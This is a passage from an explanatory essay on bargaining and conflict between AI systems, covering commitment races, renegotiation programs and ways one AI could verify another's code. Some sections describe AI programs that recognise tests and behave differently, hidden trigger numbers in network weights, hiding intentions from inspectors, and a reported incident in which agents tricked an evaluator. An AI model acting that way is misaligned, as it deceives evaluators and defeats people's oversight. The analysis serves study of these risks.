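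An outside buyer makes this easier, because it will complain if it isn't paid. In the dispute over the resource, neither side owes more than 15, so a deposit of 15 from each covers every payment. After paying what they owe from the deposits, A and B are left with the 60/40 division, which both prefer to war.

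## Two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent

Most of the schemes so far fail if the parties can't bind themselves firmly enough, but two AIs can also end up at war because both can bind themselves perfectly. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), which sets out plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Two AIs each build a successor agent that can make no demand other than 60 percent of a contested resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has built. By the time they find out, both demands are locked in and neither successor can back down.

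Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a war costs each side 15, as before, but the two sides are now equally strong. War is then worth 35 to each. If neither locks in a demand, they divide the resource evenly. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other accepts the remaining 40 when it finds out, because 40 is more than the 35 it expects from war.

| | B doesn't lock | B locks |
| --- | --- | --- |
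| A doesn't lock | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks | 60, 40 | 35, 35 |

If B locks in its demand with probability q, A gets 60 − 25q on average by locking and 50 − 10q by not locking, so locking is better for A when q is below 2/3. This is another game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each side locks with probability 2/3, so they both lock and end up fighting 4 times in 9. Each gets 43.3 on average, compared with 50 if neither could lock in a demand.

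These odds assume that each side knows how likely the other is to lock. If each puts the chance at one half, both lock and war is certain, but if each puts it at three quarters, neither locks. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), doubts that AIs would have accurate beliefs about this. A could study how B behaved in earlier disputes, but the stakes were probably lower then, and B may since have changed its view of how others reason. The real rate could therefore be much higher or lower than the illustrative 4 in 9.

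### Racing to commit first

If B learns about A's lock before making its own, B gives way. Each side therefore wants to lock early and make sure the other knows. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this race between agents that choose purely by expected consequences. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation.

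A's lock can affect what B does only if B knows about it. Even if A locked first, say last week, B may lock too if it hasn't heard.

The race also rewards agents for committing before they have thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

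The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the running example, both solutions give each side 50. But suppose B has no use for more than 60 units. B's largest possible gain over war is then 25, while A's is 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 51.4. The Nash solution still gives A 50. If A insists on 51.4 and B refuses to take less than 50, they fight a war that destroys 30 units over a difference of 1.4.

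Kokotajlo argues that even agents this intelligent might not see the problem coming, because they have to decide how long to think before they commit, and the race pushes them to stop too early. Costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, but humans can't edit their own code to bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

An agent can also discourage locks without always fighting them. Suppose A commits in advance to give way to a lock on 60 with probability 0.59 and to fight otherwise. B then gets 49.75 on average by locking, slightly less than the 50 it would get by asking for half. If B locks anyway, A averages 37.95, only about 2 less than if it always gave way. But B has to know about this policy before it locks, so A must still commit first. If B is equally convinced that 60 is its fair share, they fight 41 percent of the time.

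### Why looking first can be costly

One fix is for each AI to add a clause that withdraws its demand for 60 percent if the other has also locked in a demand. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might refuse to include such a clause, because the other side could exploit it by making a high demand.

Suppose that two locks with the clause cancel out and lead to an even split. If only A's lock has the clause, A withdraws and B gets 60. If neither lock has it, the AIs fight. Including the clause therefore has the same payoffs as not locking did in the original game, and leaving it out has the same payoffs as locking, so the AIs are still playing Chicken. B might also raise its demand to just under 65, since A would still rather accept a little over 35 than fight.

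In June 2026 DiGiovanni described a more general model of such disputes, and *Taboo “equilibrium”* builds on it. The model splits a dispute into two stages, before and after each AI knows which program the other has finally chosen. In the second stage, the programs bargain by each reporting its demand and what it will do if they fail to agree. They then either divide the resource or carry out those plans.

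Before choosing a whole program, each AI can influence the bargaining by making a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than half, or handing all later decisions to a successor with a particular goal. This lets the AI learn more before it decides the rest, but it can still cause a war, for example if both AIs insist on at least 51 percent. The AIs can also spend the time thinking, or developing better ways to prove what they have committed to.

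Another option is to open or close an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust and on which they register their commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. B might lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping that A will see it and adapt. If A shows that it has closed its channel, B has less reason to lock in early, because A won't see the demand. This is risky, since B can close its own channel for the same reason, and then neither can avoid a clash.

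The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information about its strength. The AIs don't have to commit at the same moment, and DiGiovanni doesn't assume they reach an equilibrium.

Opening the channel can also put the AI that looks at a disadvantage. Suppose A has registered a program and B can read it before choosing. If B looks, it probably means to adapt to whatever it finds, so A has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who has looked. If B expects such a program to demand 64, it expects to get 36 by looking. If B locks in 60 without looking, it gets 60 if A's program gives way and 35 if it doesn't. B therefore does better not to look if it thinks there is more than a 4 percent chance that A's program will give way.

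DiGiovanni argues that two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the dispute, which evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. This is a reply to people who hope that sufficiently rational AIs will reason so similarly that each can count on the other to make the same fair demand. In Kokotajlo's example, picking different formulas for a fair deal was enough to make the two AIs' demands incompatible.

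### Falling back on a simulated war

If the AIs can't rule out a clash, they can still make it less destructive. In a *simulated conflict*, they bargain as they would have anyway, but if bargaining fails, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni presents this as a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves both sides at least as well off however they would have bargained.

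A *renegotiation program* can implement this. It contains a default program, which bargains as the AI would have done without the scheme, and a proposal to replace any war that results:

```
RENEGOTIATE(other):
    if other is not a renegotiation program:
        do what DEFAULT does against other
    else:
        result = what DEFAULT and other's default
                 would do against each other
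        if result is war and both programs propose
                the same replacement:
            carry out the replacement
        else:
            do my part of result
```

Suppose both defaults are "demand 60 and fight if refused", and both replacements are "divide the resource according to the odds in a simulated war". At equal odds, each side gets 50, minus the resources used to run the simulation. The AIs could instead hold a lottery at the simulated odds. The loser would normally want to fight, but if an AI can build a successor that is certain to fight for 60, it can presumably also build one that is certain to accept the lottery's result.

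This program never lowers its demand, unlike a lock with a withdrawal clause. If B locks in 60 percent and hasn't agreed to renegotiate, A's program fights.

The replacement can still be a conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A and B negotiate over the values of a jointly built successor. A demands a 50 percent share, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same two demands, but when these clash, each side tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

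DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each side would choose a renegotiation program over its default:

- The two sides choose their programs independently, so neither choice influences the other.
- Each program can read the other and work out what its default would have done.
- Each side is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs don't agree on a replacement, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default.
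- If a side expects to do equally well either way, it chooses to renegotiate.

Suppose these conditions hold and A is deciding whether to put its default inside a renegotiation program. If B's program proposes the same replacement, A does better whenever the defaults would have fought and equally well otherwise. If B's program proposes a different replacement or none, it responds to A as it would have if A had used its default alone. So A is never worse off for being willing to renegotiate.

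The condition about punishment matters most here. Without it, B's program could demand 60 from an ordinary opponent and 64 from one that renegotiates, and A might prefer to stay ordinary. DiGiovanni defends the condition by arguing that A can restrict its offer to opponents that don't do this, so B would lose the replacement by demanding more. But B may base its demand on cruder information, such as whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and B itself may not intend to renegotiate. The need for independent choices may be a less serious problem. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to depend on it, but hasn't yet checked this precisely.

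The programs also have to specify the same replacement. If A specifies one simulator and B specifies another, they fight the real war. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, and that set can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

With a further assumption about punishment, they prove that each side gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. (An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.) If the only peaceful divisions are the ones in the table above, this guarantees each side 40, which is 5 more than it would get from a war. But if A and B can divide the resource in any way, one efficient outcome gives B everything. A's guarantee is then zero, which protects it only from wars worse than complete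 surrender.

DiGiovanni now thinks the algorithm behind this guarantee needs reworking. The algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional would probably solve this, but DiGiovanni hasn't confirmed that it does.

### When cheaper conflict raises demands

The main objection to simulated conflict is that it makes locking less dangerous, so the AIs will do it more often. Suppose the simulation costs each side 2, which leaves them with 48 each when both lock:

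| | B doesn't lock | B locks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doesn't lock | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks | 60, 40 | 48, 48 |

A now does better by locking, whatever B does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if B doesn't lock, and 48 instead of 40 if B does. The same is true for B, so both lock every time. The fallback leads both to demand more, but each still gets 48, compared with an average of 43.3 when a clash meant war.

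A smaller improvement would have made them worse off. Let x be what each side gets when both lock. If x is below 40, each side locks with probability 10/(50 − x) in the symmetric equilibrium. If x is 40 or more, both always lock.

| Payoff when both lock (x) | Chance that each locks | Chance that both lock | Average payoff for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 35 (the war) | 67% | 44% | 43.3 |
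| 38 | 83% | 69% | 41.7 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 48 | 100% | 100% | 48 |

As clashes become less damaging, the AIs risk them more often, and until x reaches 40, the losses from the extra clashes outweigh what the fallback saves. The two sides gain only if x is above 43.3, so the fallback has to save each side more than 8.3 of the 15 units it would lose in a war.

Following a rule that DiGiovanni suggests for choosing fallbacks can leave both sides worse off here. The rule is to offer only outcomes that are no better for the other side than giving in completely, so that the other side never prefers a clash to conceding. Giving in is worth 40, so a fallback worth 40 obeys the rule, but in the symmetric equilibrium it leaves each side with 3.3 less than it would get without any fallback. The theorem about renegotiation doesn't rule this out, because it takes each side's beliefs about the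 other's program as given. Here both sides know that the fallback exists and change their demands because of it.

Whether the fallback helps also depends on what the AIs would have done without it. If both would have locked in demands for 60 anyway, a fallback worth 48 gives each of them 13 more than the war. If both would have been cautious and split the resource evenly, the fallback leaves each of them with 2 less.

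Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games avoid this problem by shrinking the gain from daring along with the loss. The two AIs can't do that without an outsider, as in the earlier dispute over a fixed prize. Any change that raises only the payoff from a clash will make locking in a demand more attractive.

### Keeping the fallback from influencing demands

An AI that foresees this may refuse to take part in a simulated conflict unless its participation gives the other side no reason to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make that requirement precise:

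- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other side hadn't taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy the first and violate the second. In DiGiovanni's example, the agent demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the other side wouldn't take part.

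Suppose A is that agent. B has a good reason to take part, because A demands 60 either way. If B has locked in 60 too, it gets 48 by taking part and 35 by refusing. But the scheme's existence can still leave B worse off. If B doesn't lock, it gets 40, when it would have got 50 from an A that expected no fallback. If B locks and refuses to take part, A's mistaken expectation of a fallback leads to a war, when B would otherwise have got 60 and A 40.

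Participation independence is easier to meet than foreknowledge independence when the sides choose their programs independently. B's decision to take part in renegotiation can't influence A's choice of default, and A's renegotiation program makes the same demand as that default. These two facts and the assumptions about punishment are enough for each side to prefer renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence can still fail, because A can choose a more aggressive default if it expects B to take part.

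DiGiovanni says the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, although some researchers in the field consider it important. With foreknowledge independence, adding a fallback to an AI wouldn't change what the AI demands, so the fallback couldn't cause extra wars with opponents that refuse to use it.

The choice between the two requirements could affect the order in which developers build such systems. A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. If the successor acquires this goal before setting its demands, it has a reason for restraint, because it would lose something if an opponent carried out a threat. If the original agent sets the demands first, knowing that any threat will target a goal it doesn't care about, it can be reckless. Foreknowledge independence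 would therefore favour adopting the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni regards both definitions as provisional, and whether AIs would insist on foreknowledge independence remains an open question.

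## Proving to another machine which program is running

Renegotiation programs work by reading each other's code, so the code that A shows must be the code that A will run. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton and colleagues suggest that AGIs could let their counterparts inspect copies of them. A reader asked how a counterpart would verify that it had received a true copy.

One of the post's authors replied that this was an important question, and that skipping over such practical problems can make the case for optimism look stronger than it is. There was plenty of work on open-source game theory (the study of program games), but to the author's knowledge no paper really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other agent's actual code. The post had assumed that AGIs might find solutions that people can't anticipate. But they might just as well find new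 ways to deceive each other, and the author wasn't sure which would become easier as agents got smarter.

In a later model, Duclaux and colleagues let programs act on partial information about each other, but that information still always comes from the program the opponent really submitted.

Even a true copy wouldn't be enough. Before B relies on A to honour a result, it needs evidence for three separate claims:

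- This program is the one running on A's side.
- It will honour the result in the case that matters, such as after a defeat.
- Nothing outside the program, such as a second copy, an earlier arrangement or a human owner, can undo the commitment.

Imperfect evidence can be enough. In the surprise-attack example, B gets 40 if both sides honour the division and 5 if only B does. If B plans to attack, a genuine treaty program on A's side attacks too, and B gets 25. B should therefore honour the division if it thinks the chance that A will is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The threshold for A is the same.

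But all three claims have to be true. If B gives each an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that they all hold is only 51 percent, and B attacks. The threshold also rises with the damage a surprise attack would do. If an attack would leave B with −100 instead of 5, B has to be 89 percent sure.

### Fingerprints of a program

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A can send B the fingerprint of its treaty program today and the program itself next month. B computes the program's fingerprint, and if it matches the one A sent, A hasn't changed the program. Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it binds A only to the contents of the file, not to any action.

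For a large neural network, A can build a tree of fingerprints. It cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. A can later show B a single block and prove that it belongs to the file by supplying the fingerprints along the path to the top. For a 32-gigabyte file in four-kilobyte blocks, the proof needs 23 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

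None of this shows that A runs the file. A could hash one program and fight with another. Hiding a secret key inside the treaty program doesn't help much. If B sends a random message for the program to sign with that key, a modified program could run the original in a container, pass it the message and return the genuine signature. A key that belongs to the machine would work better.

### A chip that vouches for its program

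An *attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about which program it has loaded. The chip needs a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that inventors could use to show an idea and then delete it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general method, which usually goes like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it.
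2. When A starts the treaty program, the chip hashes the code and data that it loads.
3. B sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number together.
5. B checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the number is the one it sent, and that the hash matches the program they agreed on.

The random number stops A from replaying an old statement. If A runs the original program inside a modified one on the same chip, the hash changes.

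Large AI systems run on several graphics processors (GPUs), so the attestation has to cover all of them. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said the technology's central limitation was that its GPU versions didn't yet support work spread over several GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that did. In that system, the main processor and the GPU each sign a statement, the GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes verification, and the machine encrypts the traffic between GPUs.

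Speed is hardly an obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

An attestation normally describes a program at the moment it starts. If somebody takes over the program later, B still has a validly signed statement that is no longer true. *EnclaveX* (2026) therefore adds a module to the operating system that measures machine-learning programs while they run. B should also require a measurement of the model itself, because an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026).

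B also has to know what the hashed program does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that such evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it. If A says that the hash belongs to "treaty program, version 4", B learns very little until it has the file and works out what the file does.

The harder problem is that B has to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted hardware as fast but dependent on the chip's vendor and on the quality of its implementation. If the vendor is in A's country, A may be able to make it certify a false key. Researchers have also published many successful attacks on supposedly secure hardware, and A can work on its own machines in private for as long as it likes. B could ask for statements from two chips by different makers, at least one of them beyond A's influence, so that A would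 have to defeat both.

### Proving that a model produced an output

With a cryptographic proof, B doesn't have to trust A's hardware. A first commits to its network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds. It then sends B an output and a proof that a network with those weights produced that output from a given input. B can check the proof without running the network, and in some systems without seeing the weights.

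A short check can verify the result of a long computation. Suppose A claims that multiplying the matrices X and Y gives Z. Most of a neural network's computation consists of such products. B picks a random list of numbers r, works out X(Yr) and compares it with Zr. The two are equal if A's claim is true, and almost certainly differ if it is false, because A didn't know r when it made the claim. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the usual way of computing the product takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

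Many proof systems use the more elaborate sumcheck protocol. As Xia and colleagues explain, it reduces a claim about a huge sum to a series of short rounds. Each round uses a new random challenge and halves the number of terms. For steps that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for a conversation. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking outputs despite small numerical differences between runs, cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A language model makes a new pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken more than 18 days to prove.

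Newer systems prove a whole reply at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Solberg uses FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, for comparison. It handles a much larger model, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens.

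Some details that hardly matter to an ordinary customer would matter a great deal to B:

- *Hidden instructions.* A could tell its model to sound peaceful before passing on B's question. Sable's proof covers the complete input, so B can reject a proof that includes text it hasn't seen.
- *Repeated attempts.* Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so A could ask a hundred times and send only the answer it likes. In Sable, a number supplied by B fixes the random choices. A can still refuse to answer until B's number happens to suit it, so B should count refusals.
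- *Missing words.* Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as a complete, shorter reply. B would want to know if the next word was "unless".
- *Leaks.* Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little of the network, and about 19,000 of them are enough to reconstruct every weight. FlashProve hides the weights.

### Why two honest runs can differ

A can also fail a check without cheating, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests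 it is handling together. The differences are tiny, but once one changes a token, every later token may change too.

Solberg avoids this problem by converting the model to one that uses only whole numbers and gives exactly the same result every time. But on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's only 86.3 percent of the time. If the mismatches were independent, the two models would agree on 20 tokens in a row about one time in 20. A can solve this by using the converted model for its real decisions, but B then has to test that model instead of the original.

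In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the outputs of models as companies serve them, in floating point. Despite the name, this isn't Anthropic's system. The preprint reports a time of 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size that Sable handles.

### Checking only part of the computation

Proofs take less computation if B agrees to check only a sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which A commits to the value of every neuron during a run. B picks an output neuron at random and checks it against the neurons that feed into it. B then moves to one of those neurons and repeats the check until it reaches the input. B has to follow a whole path because a substituted model can usually be detected only in the late layers, which a single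 random check could easily miss.

This cuts the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds but weakens the guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues guarantee only that B will notice if A used a model that behaves substantially differently from the agreed one. A program that honours every result except a defeat might differ from the agreed one in only a few places.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead gives exact proofs for a few parts of the computation. In its largest run, on a model with 70 billion parameters and at most eight tokens, the prover committed to all 163 parts and proved five of them, two fixed and three chosen at random from the other 161. If it had cheated in just one of those 161 parts, the chance of catching it would have been less than 2 percent. Deterring such a cheat would require a penalty more than 50 times the gain. That might work for a company that answers millions of questions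 and would eventually be caught, but A only has to deceive B once.

The recent results look like this, although the systems prove different things on different machines:

| System | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | A whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | One token after 1,024 others | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 |
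| Song's FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | An output computed in floating point | 450 s |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts, at most 8 tokens | 1,259 s |

### Why no checker works for every program

Suppose B now has the right program and wants to know whether it will honour the result. Ideally, B would have a checker that answers this correctly for any program. No such checker can exist. If one did, A could write this:

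```
TRAP:
    ask the checker whether TRAP honours the result
    if the answer is yes:
        attack
    else:
        honour the result
```

Whichever answer the checker gives about TRAP is wrong. TRAP can refer to itself because programs can contain complete descriptions of themselves. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this impossibility result to every question about what programs do, rather than how they are written, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

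A treaty is still possible despite the theorem, because B doesn't need a checker that works for every program. It can use one that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to sign when it gets that answer. FairBot does much the same when it fails to find a proof. A then has to supply a program simple enough to pass. Duclaux and colleagues, for instance, admit only programs that always reach a decision against each other. An AI system that is too complicated to check could hand the decision to a small program that B can check.

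In principle, B could also check a neural network that reads a prompt of limited length and picks an action. Such a network always finishes, so B could simply try every prompt. But Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, and the number of possible prompts of 4,096 tokens has more than 21,000 digits. (An agent that keeps notes and runs its own code can carry out any computation if it has enough memory, which brings Rice's theorem back.)

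### What a network's weights leave out

B can search a short treaty program for the line about what happens after a defeat, but a network has no such line. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B consists mostly of about 32 billion whole numbers between −127 and 127, and none of them alone means "attack if we lose". The network's response to a defeat depends on how those numbers combine with the exact input, including the wording of the news.

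In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä compares this with biology. Nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action, and after years of effort, researchers have mostly failed to understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Leskelä suspects that even agents much more capable than a large network could remain unable to understand it.

One commenter doubted the comparison with the worm, because biologists have a map of its connections but not the strength of each one, whereas B would have every weight in A's network and could at least run it. The commenter also thought it somewhat likely that advanced AIs would find it easier to scrutinise a large network than to hide intentions in one. This seems to be the main disagreement, and neither side had direct evidence about attempts to hide intentions in a network.

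B may understand how A reached its past decisions and still be unable to predict what A will do in this dispute. Leskelä thinks this is especially likely if one side is more capable than the other or the two are adversaries. A might divide itself into modules so that B has to examine only the one that deals with treaties. But the rest of A could misuse an honest module, for example by giving it a false account of who won.

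Leskelä also describes how the problem might ease over time. The first very capable AI systems could be bad at proving their intentions. If being trusted benefits them enough, they would have a reason to redesign themselves, and their successors could make commitments that others can check. But Clifton and colleagues warned that a war may happen before those successors exist.

### Programs that recognise a test

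B can also test a copy of A's program in simulated crises to see whether it ever betrays anyone, without having to understand the network. B may not need the copy, because *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. It takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. Chips can also sign test results, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists systems that certify a model's performance, fairness or safety scores in this way.

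These methods prevent A from showing one model to the auditor and using another in the crisis, but a single model could still behave differently when it detects a test.

Suppose B thinks A's program is equally likely to be honest or treacherous. A treacherous program behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise betrays B. If it has a 90 percent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing 20 tests is 12 percent. After 20 passes, B can be 89 percent sure that the program is honest, well above the 57 percent it needs. But if all the tests share a feature that reveals them as tests, a treacherous program passes every one. B then learns nothing from the passes, however many there are, so it stays only 50 percent sure and attacks.

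In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that the agents cooperated to trick the evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for other agents. Given these reports, B can't assume that a capable system will treat a test as a real crisis, though the incident doesn't show that an agent would fake peaceful intentions.

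A could also build in a trigger that no test will find. For example, its network might attack only after reading a particular 256-bit number, which A plans to send once the war is worth starting. B has no realistic chance of testing that number by luck. In ordinary code, B might notice the instruction that compares each message with a stored value, but it might miss the same check in a network with 32 billion weights.

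One defence is to make the real decision look like another test. A and B could seal the program off from the outside world, give it a hundred equally convincing accounts of the result, and only afterwards draw lots to decide which of its answers counts. To betray B in the real case, the program would have to do so in many of the others, where B would see it. This works for a single decision about a division. It is much harder if the program has to keep running an army, because the surrounding war would be very difficult to fake.

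### What lies outside the program

Suppose B has established that A's treaty program is running on a genuine chip and would give up the resource after losing. A may still have a second machine that runs a different program and commands the army. The attestation and any proof about the treaty program's outputs would be valid, but that program would have no control over what A does.

Leskelä describes a version of this problem that exists even if A has only one mind and opens it completely. Before making itself transparent, A could secretly change its environment, for example by setting up a factory that will build and launch drones in a month, and then redesign itself into an agent that sincerely intends to keep the peace. B could read all of A's intentions and find nothing wrong, because the attack no longer depends on them.

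B could demand that A disclose everything relevant it knows. Leskelä considers this impossibly strict, because tiny differences between two agents' beliefs can turn out to matter, and finding them all would take too many resources.

Unequal ability makes such tricks more likely to succeed. Leskelä points out that A can have this advantage without being more capable overall, if B has a blind spot in one area, such as biology or the security of its own satellites. Simple physical devices don't fully solve this. A might put its missiles behind a lock that B understands perfectly, but A also designed everything around the lock.

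Attestation can help if A's weapons can be fired with only one key and that key exists only inside the treaty program's protected environment. A second copy then can't fire them. The weapons could also require a cryptographic proof that the treaty program gave the order. At Sable's speed, a proof about a 4,096-token decision would delay each launch by just under two minutes. But B would have to find all of A's weapons and inspect them to confirm that they have these locks.

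If every chip that A has declared attests that it isn't running a rival copy, then no copy is running on those chips. But A might also have undeclared chips, or a copy in storage that it will start later.

A human owner can interfere without changing the program, by switching off the machine or feeding it false information. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that external tools and services remain outside the protected boundary. If the treaty program gives up the resource when it receives a report that A has lost, A's owner can send it a false report that A has won. The parties can prevent this deception by having the program accept only a result that both sides have signed. They would also need a rule for what happens if the machine stops responding, because otherwise A's owner could escape the treaty by switching it off.

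B can't prove that no hidden arrangement exists, so it has to judge how likely one is. If it is 95 percent sure which program is running and 95 percent sure what that program will do, it still needs to put the chance that nothing outside will interfere at 63 percent or more. Leskelä expects such judgements to depend partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. A good record may not be worth much, though. An agent that expects the stakes to rise has a reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. (A far more capable arbiter might judge better than B could.)

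All this checking also requires B's cooperation, so promises may be easier to make credible than threats, an effect Leskelä considers important. B has good reason to verify A's promise to keep the peace, but much less reason to help A prove that a threat is real, and it can refuse to look. The exception is a crude device that anyone can understand at a glance, which is better suited to a threat of destruction than to a detailed treaty.

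| Method | Is this program running? | What will it do? | Can something outside undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprint of the file | Shows only that the file hasn't changed | No evidence | No evidence |
| Attestation | Yes, if the chip and its maker are trustworthy | No evidence | Helps if A's weapons obey only the attested program |
| Full proof of an output | Yes, for that output | Shows the answer to that input | Helps if A's weapons demand such a proof |
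| Sampled proof | Catches large substitutions, but can miss small ones | Weak evidence about that input | No evidence |
| Mathematical proof about the code | No evidence | Yes, for small programs written to allow it | No evidence |
| Reading the weights | No evidence | Limited, especially if A is hiding something | No evidence |
| Behavioural tests | No evidence | Only if the program can't recognise them | No evidence |
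| Inspecting A's history, chips and weapons | Some evidence | Some evidence | Makes interference less likely but can't rule it out |

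## Enforcing the result with escrow, a joint successor or an arbiter

Even if B were certain that A meant to keep the deal, A might change its mind after becoming stronger. Under a 60/40 division, both sides prefer the deal to war when they sign it. Suppose A then develops better weapons, and its chance of winning rises from 60 to 80 percent. War is now worth 65 to A, while the deal is still worth 60, so A will break the deal unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 5.

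B could give A some of its 40 units to prevent an attack. At the new odds, war is worth only 5 to B, so it would give up as much as 35 units to avoid war. But if B expects this, it may prefer to attack at the start, while war is still worth 25 to it.

### When a shift in power leads to war

Powell gives a general condition under which two sides can't avoid such a war, even if neither has any secrets:

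δM_A(later) − M_A(now) > V − (M_A(now) + M_B(now))

V is the total value the two sides have to divide, M is what a side can get by fighting, and δ is how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit today. The left-hand side of the condition measures how much A's power grows, and the right-hand side is what the two save by not fighting. The same condition covers surprise attacks, because a side that bargains instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival.

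In the running example, A and B save 30 by avoiding a war. Suppose they are patient, so δ is close to 1, and little of the resource's value arrives before A grows stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, war becomes worth 20 more to A, and peace is still possible. If it rises to 95 percent, war will be worth 80 to A, and A can't credibly promise to accept less. B can then expect at most 20, so it attacks now and gets 25.

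Even the rise to 80 percent is dangerous if A can dictate the terms once it is stronger. A will then leave B with only 5, so it has to give B another 20 in advance to stop B from attacking. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* shows that war follows if the rising side can't raise enough to give in advance. Anything that lets it commit to giving more, such as foreign aid or access to credit, makes war less likely. A deposit works the same way, because B can count on 20 more if A would forfeit 20 by breaking the deal.

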